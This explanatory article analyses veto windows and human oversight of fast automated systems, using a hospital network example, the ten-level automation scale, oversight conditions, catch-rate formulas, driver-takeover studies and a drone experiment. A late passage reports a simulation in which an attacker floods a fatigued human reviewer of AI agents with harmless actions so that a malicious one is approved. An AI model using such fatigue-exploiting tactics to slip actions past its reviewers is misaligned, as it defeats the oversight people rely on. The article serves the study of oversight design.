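# Veto windows and human oversight of fast automated systems

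## What a veto window is and what would make it real oversight

Some automated systems announce an action, wait for a set time and then carry it out unless a person stops them. That wait is the veto window, and it often lasts only seconds. Designers include one when a system has to act fast but people still want to be able to stop it, as in controlling armed drones or defending computer networks.

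Suppose a security program monitors a hospital's computer network at night and detects a server sending a large volume of data to an outside address. The program alerts the supervisor that it will disconnect the server in 20 seconds, and displays a button to stop it. If the transfer is theft, every second of delay loses more patient records. But it may be a backup that an engineer scheduled that afternoon and recorded in a change log, which the supervisor can open in another program. In that case, disconnecting the server would leave the wards without their medication lists.

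If she does nothing, the server goes offline at second 20. This design is execute-unless-vetoed, which older literature calls management by exception. If the program had left the server connected until she clicked "yes", the design would be approve-to-execute, or management by consent. If the transfer is the backup, cutting the server off is a wrong action, meaning one that a well-informed supervisor with enough time would have stopped. If the transfer is theft, pressing the button is a false veto. The arrangement is useful as oversight only if she can tell whether the transfer is a backup or theft, and act on that, before the time runs out.

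### The ten-level scale and the meaning of silence

The standard vocabulary for such arrangements comes from undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, particularly supervisory control, in which a person monitors automation and occasionally intervenes instead of operating it directly. Engineers already had Fitts's 1951 list, which sorted tasks into those that people do better, such as exercising judgment and improvising, and those that machines do better, such as responding quickly to signals. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't.

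The scale has ten levels. In the wording now in common use they run as follows, with the consequence of human silence beside each.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
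| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action has already gone ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The action has already gone ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The action has already gone ahead |
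| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The action has already gone ahead |

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell match management by consent to level 5 and management by exception to level 6. In their drone simulation, the level-6 design gave operators up to 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing.

The computer's share of the work hardly changes between levels 5 and 6. At both levels it has chosen the action and can carry it out. But if the supervisor doesn't respond, the server stays connected at level 5 and goes offline at level 6. She may be silent because she agrees, but she may also still be reading, dealing with another alert, or away from her desk, or the link to her screen may have failed. At level 6, any lapse of attention or technical fault on her side therefore counts as approval.

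Level 5 has risks too. If the transfer is theft, an approve-to-execute program lets it continue while nobody answers, and designers choose level 6 where they fear delay more than error. A click also doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision. People tend to accept what a machine proposes without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias, and a tired supervisor can approve a proposal as absently as she can ignore one. But a click does show that someone was at the desk. Hospital staff who read the logs the next morning and find no veto at 3:10 can't tell whether the supervisor agreed or was away.

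The scale also doesn't specify how long the veto window must be. Windows of two minutes, twenty seconds and a fifth of a second are all level 6, although the shortest is in practice level 7, where the human learns of the action afterwards. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time" to stop the action. The table uses a later phrase, "restricted time", which is less generous and sets no minimum.

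### Stages of automation, and the case against levels

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper's premise is that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it, so designers must consider what each choice will leave for the person to do.

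In the hospital, the program gathers the traffic data, compares it with the usual pattern and labels it as theft, all without the supervisor. She comes in only after the program has decided to cut off the server, and she can veto that decision and the action that follows. But what she knows about the case comes from the program's data gathering and analysis. If nobody connected the program to the change log, her screen won't show the backup either, and she will be judging the program's conclusion from the same incomplete data that produced it. "Level 6" correctly describes her formal right to veto, but not her dependence on the program's data.

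*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Pentagon to abandon levels. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Levels also suggest that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, when in practice it performs several functions at once, each with its own division of labor, and can be at more than one level at the same moment. The hospital's program, for example, might block known viruses without telling anyone, which is level 8 or higher, while it offers a veto before disconnecting servers and only recommends software updates. Program managers who used the levels as a roadmap, moving up one level at a time, got brittle designs and then needed extra staff to fill the gaps. The task force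 wanted designers instead to specify who does what, to let that vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the user, and to make trade-offs visible, such as better performance in expected situations against resilience in unexpected ones.

A related complaint is that the scale gives designers no guidance. Sheridan replies in his book that it was never intended to in the original paper. The task force partly agreed. It described his taxonomy as a vocabulary for the state of interaction "at any given time during a mission" and blamed popularizers for the misreading. Sheridan and the task force therefore disagree less than the word "abandon" suggests.

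Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, disagree about whether levels of automation predict anything. Kaber questioned their use in design, and Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that a simplified or elaborated version of the model could meet some of the concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism and wrote of "a frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what people observe in real operations. On either view, level 6 is still a usable description of one function at one moment, but a poor basis for forecasting how well the supervisor will do.

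### In, on and out of the loop

Policy debates mostly use coarser terms. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, gives their usual meanings. A human is in the loop when the system does what the human tells it to, on the loop when the human oversees the system and may override it, and out of the loop when the system is fully autonomous and runs without human supervision. The hospital supervisor is in the loop under approve-to-execute and on the loop under execute-unless-vetoed.

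These labels record who has a right to intervene, but not whether that person can use it. The hospital's supervisor would still be on the loop if her window shrank from 20 seconds to two, if the alert showed only an error code, or if she had 300 servers to watch and six alerts open. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene effectively either. In testimony to Canada's parliament, available on openparliament.ca, a witness used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks over the machine's output for three to five seconds. The witness considered human intervention meaningful only when people have enough time to understand the decision and enough training and support.

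One classification does account for time. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for people who work on the regulation of medical products, distinguishes direct control, supervisory control and no control. Under both supervisory control and no control, the AI senses, decides and acts on its own, but under "no control" the human "cannot intervene in a timely fashion". By that definition, shortening the veto window enough can move a system from supervisory control to no control, even if it nominally still has a supervisor and nothing else about it changes.

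### Four conditions for effective oversight

A test of real oversight therefore has to look at the person's situation as well as her formal rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test, drawing on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and holds that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

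Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. People lack it if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. An unattractive option still counts, so a working button that stops a whole production line gives the overseer causal power even when there is no reason to press it. Time affects causal power only when the chance to override is so brief, such as a split second, that the person may not manage to press the button. The hospital supervisor has causal power if she is at her desk, the button works and the program obeys it up to second 20.

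Epistemic access means knowing well enough what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A few seconds to react to a warning may be too short to learn even that much, and here the hospital case looks weak. If the supervisor needs 40 seconds to find the deciding entry in the change log, she has time to press the button but not to find out whether she should, so she is guessing either way. Whether the window is long enough depends on how long that check takes. Lengthening the window would help, but so would listing the day's scheduled transfers next to the alert, which might cut the check to five seconds without changing the timer.

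Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. Drugs, seizures, lack of sleep and tedium can all remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. They attribute this to the job, not to a flaw in her character. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also relates self-control to the job, linking it to stimulating tasks and a degree of autonomy at work. If the hospital's program has raised 400 alerts this year and been right every time, the supervisor's attention at ten past three depends on how the hospital has arranged her shift.

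The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests at stake. Ill will would violate this condition, and so would an ordinary incentive not to intervene. Overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. A hospital that requires a written justification only when its supervisor vetoes an output gives her a reason to let the timer run out.

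Very fast reactions are a hard case for any such account. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worker who sees a factory robot about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex, with milliseconds to spare. They count this as a real decision and the worker as an effective overseer, though they concede that others may see only an instinctive reaction. Horowitz and Scharre, two writers on autonomous weapons, had used a reflex to illustrate the opposite, an operator who just hits a button whenever a lamp lights up. The two examples are compatible, because the factory worker sees the robot arm and the person in its path and so knows everything that matters, while the other operator knows only that a light is on. A very short window can be enough when the danger is plain at a glance, but an overseer can't tell at a glance whether a data transfer is theft or a backup.

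Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions of moral responsibility, so on their account an overseer is effective when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A supervisor who had no time to find out about the backup was therefore not an effective overseer, and she is not morally responsible for the missing medication lists, whatever duties the law or her contract may assign to her. People seem to experience oversight in much the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw drones without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence of how the role feels, and only indirectly of how well people perform it.

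The weak point of the four conditions as a standard is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and propose no threshold, so two people can accept every definition and still disagree about whether 20 seconds is enough. Settling that requires measurement, and the obvious measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the supervisor stops in time. It has to be read alongside the number of false vetoes, because a supervisor who stops everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. The conditions then help to explain a low catch rate, which could result from a broken button, a log the supervisor can't see, inattention, or reluctance to do the paperwork that follows a veto. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

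### Meaningful human control

A different tradition, "meaningful human control", concerns the whole system rather than the person at the screen. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the term's purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened. Many states and scholars adopted the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant.

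In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control, since that person can be able to intervene but lack the information, options or psychological capacity to do so sensibly. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control their actions when the process that leads to those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to machines, this theory yields two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

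Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If those facts had been different in a way that matters, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. If the hospital's program responded only to the volume of outgoing data, it would fail in the same way when an engineer scheduled a large backup, even if it had been right every night before.

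Tracing requires that one can follow the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If the designers made that impossible, responsibility moves to them. In the hospital, the outcome traces back to whoever set the timer at 20 seconds, perhaps without measuring how long it takes to consult the change log. If the supervisor discovered the problem in training and kept quiet, she bears some of the responsibility too.

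This account and the four conditions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always track the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. A well-built program could therefore be under human control while its supervisor is asleep. Writers on weapons disagree on this point. Roorda holds that careful planning under existing NATO targeting procedures preserves meaningful control, whereas O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens.

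A defender of a very short veto window can side with Roorda and argue that people exercised the real control earlier, when they wrote the rules. That may well be true of a given system, but then the stop button adds no control, and nobody should list the supervisor as a safeguard. Her veto adds protection only when the program's tracking fails because its designers did not foresee the situation, and then the earlier planning can't help her, however good it was. When the program mistakes a backup for theft at ten past three, the wards keep their medication lists only if she can read a change log and press a button within 20 seconds.

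## What a veto can achieve in theory: time, detection and rarity

In those 20 seconds the hospital's supervisor has to notice the alert, understand what the program is about to disconnect, decide whether to allow it, and press the button if not. If she fails at any of these steps, the veto achieves nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the conditions of Sterz and colleagues and gives similar steps: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it and be able to act on it.

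### The value of a veto

These steps make it possible to estimate what a veto is worth. To stop a wrong action, the supervisor must finish in time and must also judge correctly, so the catch rate h is a product:

h = P(finished in time) × P(right judgment, given that she finished)

Let p be the prevalence of wrong actions and f the false-veto rate, the share of right actions that she stops by mistake. L is the loss she averts by stopping a wrong action, and C is the cost of blocking a right one. In the hospital, L is the harm to the wards when they lose their medication lists, and C is the harm from a theft that continues because she stopped the program from ending it. The average value of having the veto is then

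net value per action = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C

and the veto pays when

L/C > f(1 − p) / (p·h).

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a forerunner of this calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion uses each candidate's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes, and the prior probability of a failure. The veto formula covers a narrower case, in which the machine already does the job and a person might improve the result.

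### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor's decision times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most decisions then take close to the median time, and a few take much longer. With a median of 6 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, one decision in twenty takes more than 16 seconds. Suppose also that one action in a thousand is wrong, that the supervisor recognizes 60% of wrong actions when she finishes in time, and that she mistakenly stops 1% of right actions.

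| Veto window | Decisions finished in time | Catch rate | Break-even L/C | Wrong actions stopped per 100,000 actions | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 12% | 7% | 134 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 48% | 21 | 48 | 4.6% |
| 30 seconds | 99.6% | 60% | 17 | 60 | 5.6% |

Lengthening the window from 3 to 10 seconds multiplies the catch rate by more than six. Tripling it again adds only 12 catches per 100,000 actions. By then the supervisor finishes nearly every decision but still misjudges 40% of the wrong actions, so no window can lift the catch rate above 60%. Past 10 seconds, the way to catch more is to improve her judgment. With a 10-second window, raising her accuracy on wrong actions from 60% to 75% would catch as many as giving her unlimited time at 60%.

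Longer windows also add delay, which the formula leaves out. Under execute-unless-vetoed, every action waits for the timer, including the 99,900 that are right. Extending the window from 10 to 30 seconds is worthwhile only if the extra delay does less harm per action than about 1/8,600 of L. In the hospital, the extension would allow 20 more seconds of theft on nearly every alert.

The break-even of 134 for the 3-second window assumes that the false-veto rate stays at 1%. That assumption fits a supervisor who presses the button on impulse when she is rushed. If her mistaken vetoes take as long as her correct ones, a short window prevents the same share of both, the time term cancels, and the break-even is about 17 for every window. The 3-second veto would then be nearly useless because she could rarely press in time, but each press would be as likely to be correct as under a longer window.

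The chance of finishing in time depends on the length of the window relative to the median decision time. If the log check took a median of 40 seconds, with the same spread, the hospital supervisor would finish within her 20 seconds only 12% of the time, as in the top row of the table. Listing scheduled transfers next to the alert would cut the check to 5 seconds and raise that to 99%.

A supervisor could also skip the log and judge from the alert alone. Suppose she recognizes 95% of wrong actions if she has time to check the log, and 60% from a quick look at the alert, which takes 6 seconds. In a 20-second window, checking the log catches 12% of wrong actions and the quick look catches 59%. In a 60-second window, checking the log catches 71% and the quick look 60%. A supervisor who guesses when the window is short may therefore be choosing the better option, although guessing would probably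 also raise her false-veto rate.

### How long people take in practice

The best measurements of how fast people step in come from self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the alert or the hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a long tail of slow times.

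A lognormal curve fitted these averages better than a normal one. This supports the shape in the worked example only indirectly, because it concerns differences between experiments rather than between individual decisions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation rose closely with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. A lognormal with a constant log spread behaves the same way.

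Takeover time depended heavily on circumstances. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, and having one's eyes closed beforehand added 1.19. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. They responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, though few studies made that comparison. Researchers disagree about how much having any alert helps. Zhang and colleagues put the gain at 0.58 seconds, whereas Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associated alerts with takeover times 64.7% shorter.

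People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment in the collection, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The worked example uses the same decision times for every window, so a longer window would let fewer extra people finish than the table implies. However, some people would use the added time to make a better decision.

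Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and warn that a time limit based on the mean fails the sizable minority of drivers who need much longer. Recommendations from the experiments they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, averaging a takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a buffer of 6 seconds. Even with the common limit of 7 seconds, drivers had poor situation awareness, a weak grasp of what was happening and what was likely to come next. But Liang and colleagues don't favor ever longer limits, since drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

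A supervisor as fast as these drivers, with a median of about 2.3 seconds and the spread from the worked example, would finish two-thirds of her decisions within a 3-second window. Few supervisors of software could be that fast, because their alerts are rarely as easy to grasp at a glance as a stopped car. Takeover time is also measured only to the first touch of the brake or wheel, whether or not that touch helps. Wang and Zhou studied recordings from real roads, including 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the closest call in the five seconds after the automation disengaged was worse than in the five seconds before. A median veto time of 6 seconds is therefore a reasonable guess for a simple alert, but an optimistic one for an alert that requires looking up a record.

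### Rarity

The last column of the worked example is the most discouraging. With a 10-second window, 100,000 actions produce 48 correct vetoes and 999 false ones. The supervisor lets 99% of right actions through, but there are so many of them that the 1% she stops outnumber all the wrong actions. Even if she had unlimited time and caught every wrong action, 91% of her vetoes would be mistakes. For half of her vetoes to be correct with the 10-second window, she would have to stop no more than about one right action in 2,000.

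At 400 alerts a year, the hospital would see one wrong disconnection every two and a half years. Its supervisor, with a 20-second window and a 6-second median, would stop one about every four years and make four false vetoes a year. Neither she nor her manager could tell from that record how well she was doing. The button might well do more harm than good, because letting a theft of patient records continue could do as much harm as a night without medication lists. If L and C are equal, a veto with a 10-second window does more good than harm only when more than about one action in 50 is wrong.

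But when a wrong action would be catastrophic and a false veto only a nuisance, L/C can be in the thousands, and a veto is worth having even if it is nearly always mistaken. If legitimate strikes can wait, a supervisor of armed drones may be right to stop 20 of them for every strike on civilians she prevents.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

The example treats the catch rate and the false-veto rate as separate numbers, but a supervisor who becomes more suspicious raises both. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Wrong actions look more suspicious to her on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and she vetoes any action that looks suspicious enough to exceed a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the decision criterion is the threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*,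 apply the theory to people who oversee AI and have to spot its inaccurate or unfair outputs. They point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count an output as unfair.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. With H for the share of signals detected and F for the share of false alarms,

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

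where Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the supervisor in the example, when time is no obstacle, H is 0.60 and F is 0.01. That makes d′ about 2.6 and c about 1.0, and the positive c means that she wants strong evidence before she vetoes.

How strong it should be depends on rarity and on the stakes. A formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, carries over to vetoes. She should stop an action only if her impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a right one, where

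β = (1 − p)/p × C/L.

At a prevalence of one in a thousand and equal stakes, β is 999. The table below lists the best performance the supervisor could achieve with unlimited time, assuming the same sensitivity as in the example and bell curves of equal width.

| L/C | Best catch rate | False-veto rate at that point | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.004% | 69% |
| 20 | 41% | 0.25% | 14% |
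| 100 | 65% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.9% | 1% |

A perfectly rational and alert supervisor would thus let 92% of wrong actions through if they were this rare and no more harmful than false vetoes. A low catch rate doesn't prove that the supervisor was bored or careless, although people in experiments also miss more of what they seldom see. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that when an AI is more accurate than the people deciding whether to accept its advice, they get better results by generally leaning toward acceptance.

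Punishing missed errors, or telling the supervisor to be more suspicious, moves her down the rows of the table, where she catches more errors but also stops more correct actions. To catch more errors without stopping more correct actions, she needs greater sensitivity, which has to come from something like better information or training.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a supervisor who never vetoed anything would be correct on about 99.9% of actions, and the one in the worked example, with her 10-second window, on about 98.9%. Benk and Miller found a milder version of the problem in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Participants who received an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, but neither their sensitivity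 nor their overall accuracy differed significantly. The task involved no veto, but it shows that a machine's recommendation can shift a person's threshold without a detectable change in overall accuracy.

Counting only the errors caught is no better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check recommendations supposedly made by another AI, and varied how much of its reasoning accompanied each one. Together the five caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts of the reasoning grew longer, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the model most prone to rejecting them rose from 58% to 96%.

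### When the reviewer gets tired

One way to reduce the problem of rarity is to let software approve the safest actions and send the supervisor only the rest. Suppose, again for illustration, that a filter forwards a tenth of all actions and that these include 80% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong actions among those she sees rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, and the break-even L/C for a 10-second window falls from 21 to about 2.6. But a fifth of the wrong actions never reach her. For every 100,000 actions, she stops 39 wrong ones instead of 48, but makes a tenth as many false vetoes.

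Fatigue gives a further reason to filter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a human reviewer for AI agents that run commands and edit files. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low scores through and escalates the others to the reviewer. This is approve-to-execute, though tiredness weakens a veto too. In the simulation the reviewer's reliability r depends on how many requests, ℓ, have already come in:

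r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − K))

The reviewer's capacity, K, is the number of requests the reviewer can handle without making mistakes. Each request beyond K lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20% at K + 40 requests.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled actions and varied the share that the guard escalated. Escalating too few lets dangerous actions past the guard, while escalating too many wears out the reviewer.

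| Reviewer capacity K | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every request was worse than escalating only some at all three capacities. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption. If a reviewer only ever gets worse, at some point reviewing another harmless request must take more attention than it is worth. For real people, that point depends on how fast they tire and whether breaks restore them, and the formula has no term for recovery. Turan also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes.

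The test set also limits what the percentages can show. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were labeled as needing approval or blocking, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless. The labels were also one person's judgments. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-bound reviewer, the three agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The catch-rate formula takes "right judgment" for granted, but reviewers can disagree about what the right judgment is.

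If reviewers tire in roughly this way, an attacker can exploit their fatigue. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides a single malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time, and longer streams raised that toward 80%. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions, but by 250 it succeeded just as often.

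## Experiments that compare a right of veto with a duty to approve

The catch rates and fatigue curves in the worked examples were assumptions. To measure them, researchers have to put people in charge of the same machine under different designs and count what they miss. Several early attempts used simulated drones.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four unmanned aircraft. Performance and situation awareness were best when the automation needed a person's approval to act, compared with manual control and with automation that acted unless vetoed. A follow-up by Ruff and colleagues two years later found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell, who summarize both experiments, criticize them for applying each form of control to flying, navigation and the mission at once, which made it impossible to tell which of these the advantage came from. In their own experiment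 at MIT, they fully automated the flying, kept the navigation support constant and varied only the help with the mission.

### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Twelve people took part, nine of them air force officers or officer trainees. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defenses in two 30-minute sessions. The drones started with a workable plan for 19 targets. Seven unexpected events disrupted the plan in the quiet session and 13 in the busy one, including new threats, system failures and orders to leave a target alone. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so a strike lasting several hours fitted into half an hour.

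Each person worked with one of four levels of support, so there were three people per level.

| Support | Level on the ten-level scale | What the computer did | If the supervisor did nothing at a target | Score in the busy session | Wrong targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as text | No shot | Middle | Most |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the schedule as a colored timeline | No shot | Middle | Joint fewest |
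| Active | 4 | Also marked busy periods and suggested delays | No shot | Lowest | Joint fewest |
| Super-active | 6 | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired by itself | The drone fired | Highest | Second most |

At the super-active level, a box beside the drone's timeline gave the supervisor up to 30 seconds to veto an action. It showed the action, its target and a countdown, and the supervisor could click it to cancel. At the other three levels, the supervisor armed and fired by hand.

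None of the four was strictly approve-to-execute. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the longer laboratory report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain that they left out level 5 because it was similar to levels they tested. The active level came closest, but its suggestions concerned the schedule, not the shots. The experiment therefore compares one machine that fires if its supervisor does nothing with three that don't. It can't settle whether approving a shot works better than vetoing one, and the poor scores at the active level don't contradict Ruff's first result.

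Scores ran from 0 to 1,000. In the quiet session, the four levels of support scored about the same. In the busy session, the super-active level scored highest, but only its lead over the active level was statistically significant. Over both sessions, the effect of the level of support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

The ranking also depends on the penalty for mistakes. The penalty for destroying a wrong target was 45 points, exactly what an average target earned, which made L and C in the earlier formula roughly equal. A commander who considers a strike on friendly forces ten times worse than a missed target might rank the levels differently.

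The active level failed because of its display, and the failure had little to do with consent. The display highlighted future periods in which several drones would need attention at once, and people became preoccupied with smoothing them out. They kept requesting delays for targets far ahead, or requested them too late to have much chance of approval, while drones waited for orders. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, replaced the highlighting with less conspicuous boxes and added an indicator of how likely a delay was to be granted. They then tested two further displays that looked nearly the same. Previewing how a delay would affect a single drone's schedule improved performance, but previewing the effects on all four did no better than having neither display. Display details like these can easily affect performance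 more than moving from one level of automation to the next.

### Situation awareness

The evidence that a veto leaves people better informed is weaker than the published article suggests. Cummings and Mitchell report that supervisors at the super-active level understood the current situation best (p = 0.084 for the difference between levels) but were no better at predicting what would happen next. The article attributes these results to questions that participants answered in a chat window during the mission. The laboratory report gives the same p-values but attributes them to a scale that observers filled in. According to that report, Mitchell and colleagues dropped the chat answers because the answers disagreed with the observers' ratings.

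If the laboratory report is right, the way awareness was measured may partly explain the result. One of the two indicators of current awareness was how long drones loitered at targets they had missed or should have left. At the super-active level, the computer fired as soon as the rules allowed, so fewer drones could get stuck at a target that a distracted supervisor had forgotten. A good rating could therefore reflect the computer's prompt firing as much as the supervisor's understanding.

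The results were less favorable for spare mental capacity, measured by how quickly people answered the chat questions. Supervisors at the super-active level answered about as slowly as those who did everything by hand, and more slowly than those at the two levels in between. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer fire the weapons themselves must work harder to keep track of what is happening. Handing over the action may therefore free less attention for oversight than designers expect.

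### Wrong targets

Headquarters withdrew two targets in the quiet session and three in the busy one. A red message in the chat window and a sound announced each withdrawal. The supervisor then had to remember not to fire or, at the super-active level, to stop the computer from firing. In total, the twelve supervisors destroyed one withdrawn target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones, a significant difference (p = 0.034). That is about 4% of a nominal 24 opportunities in the quiet sessions and 19% of a nominal 36 in the busy ones. The true rates are uncertain because a drone that never reached a withdrawn target couldn't fire on it.

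Supervisors at the super-active level destroyed more wrong targets than those at the passive and active levels, even though they seemed to understand the situation better. Cummings and Mitchell infer that this was automation bias, and that these supervisors left the shooting to the computer without checking it against the latest orders. According to the laboratory report, the same people readily changed the drones' routes, which they saw as their own job, but were reluctant to interfere with firing, which they saw as the computer's.

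The counts don't support that inference. The difference between the four levels was far from significant (p = 0.878), and with only eight wrong strikes in total, one or two more could change the order. The manual level had the most, although it had no automatic firing to trust. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those errors to heavy workload, a habit of scanning the screens in a fixed pattern, and the short time between an order to abort and the scheduled shot. Workload and lack of time could also explain the errors at the super-active level.

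The high p-value also doesn't show that the levels are equally safe. A researcher needs about 80 wrong actions under each design to distinguish reliably, by the usual standards, between catch rates of 80% and 60%. Each level in this experiment had about 15, from only three people.

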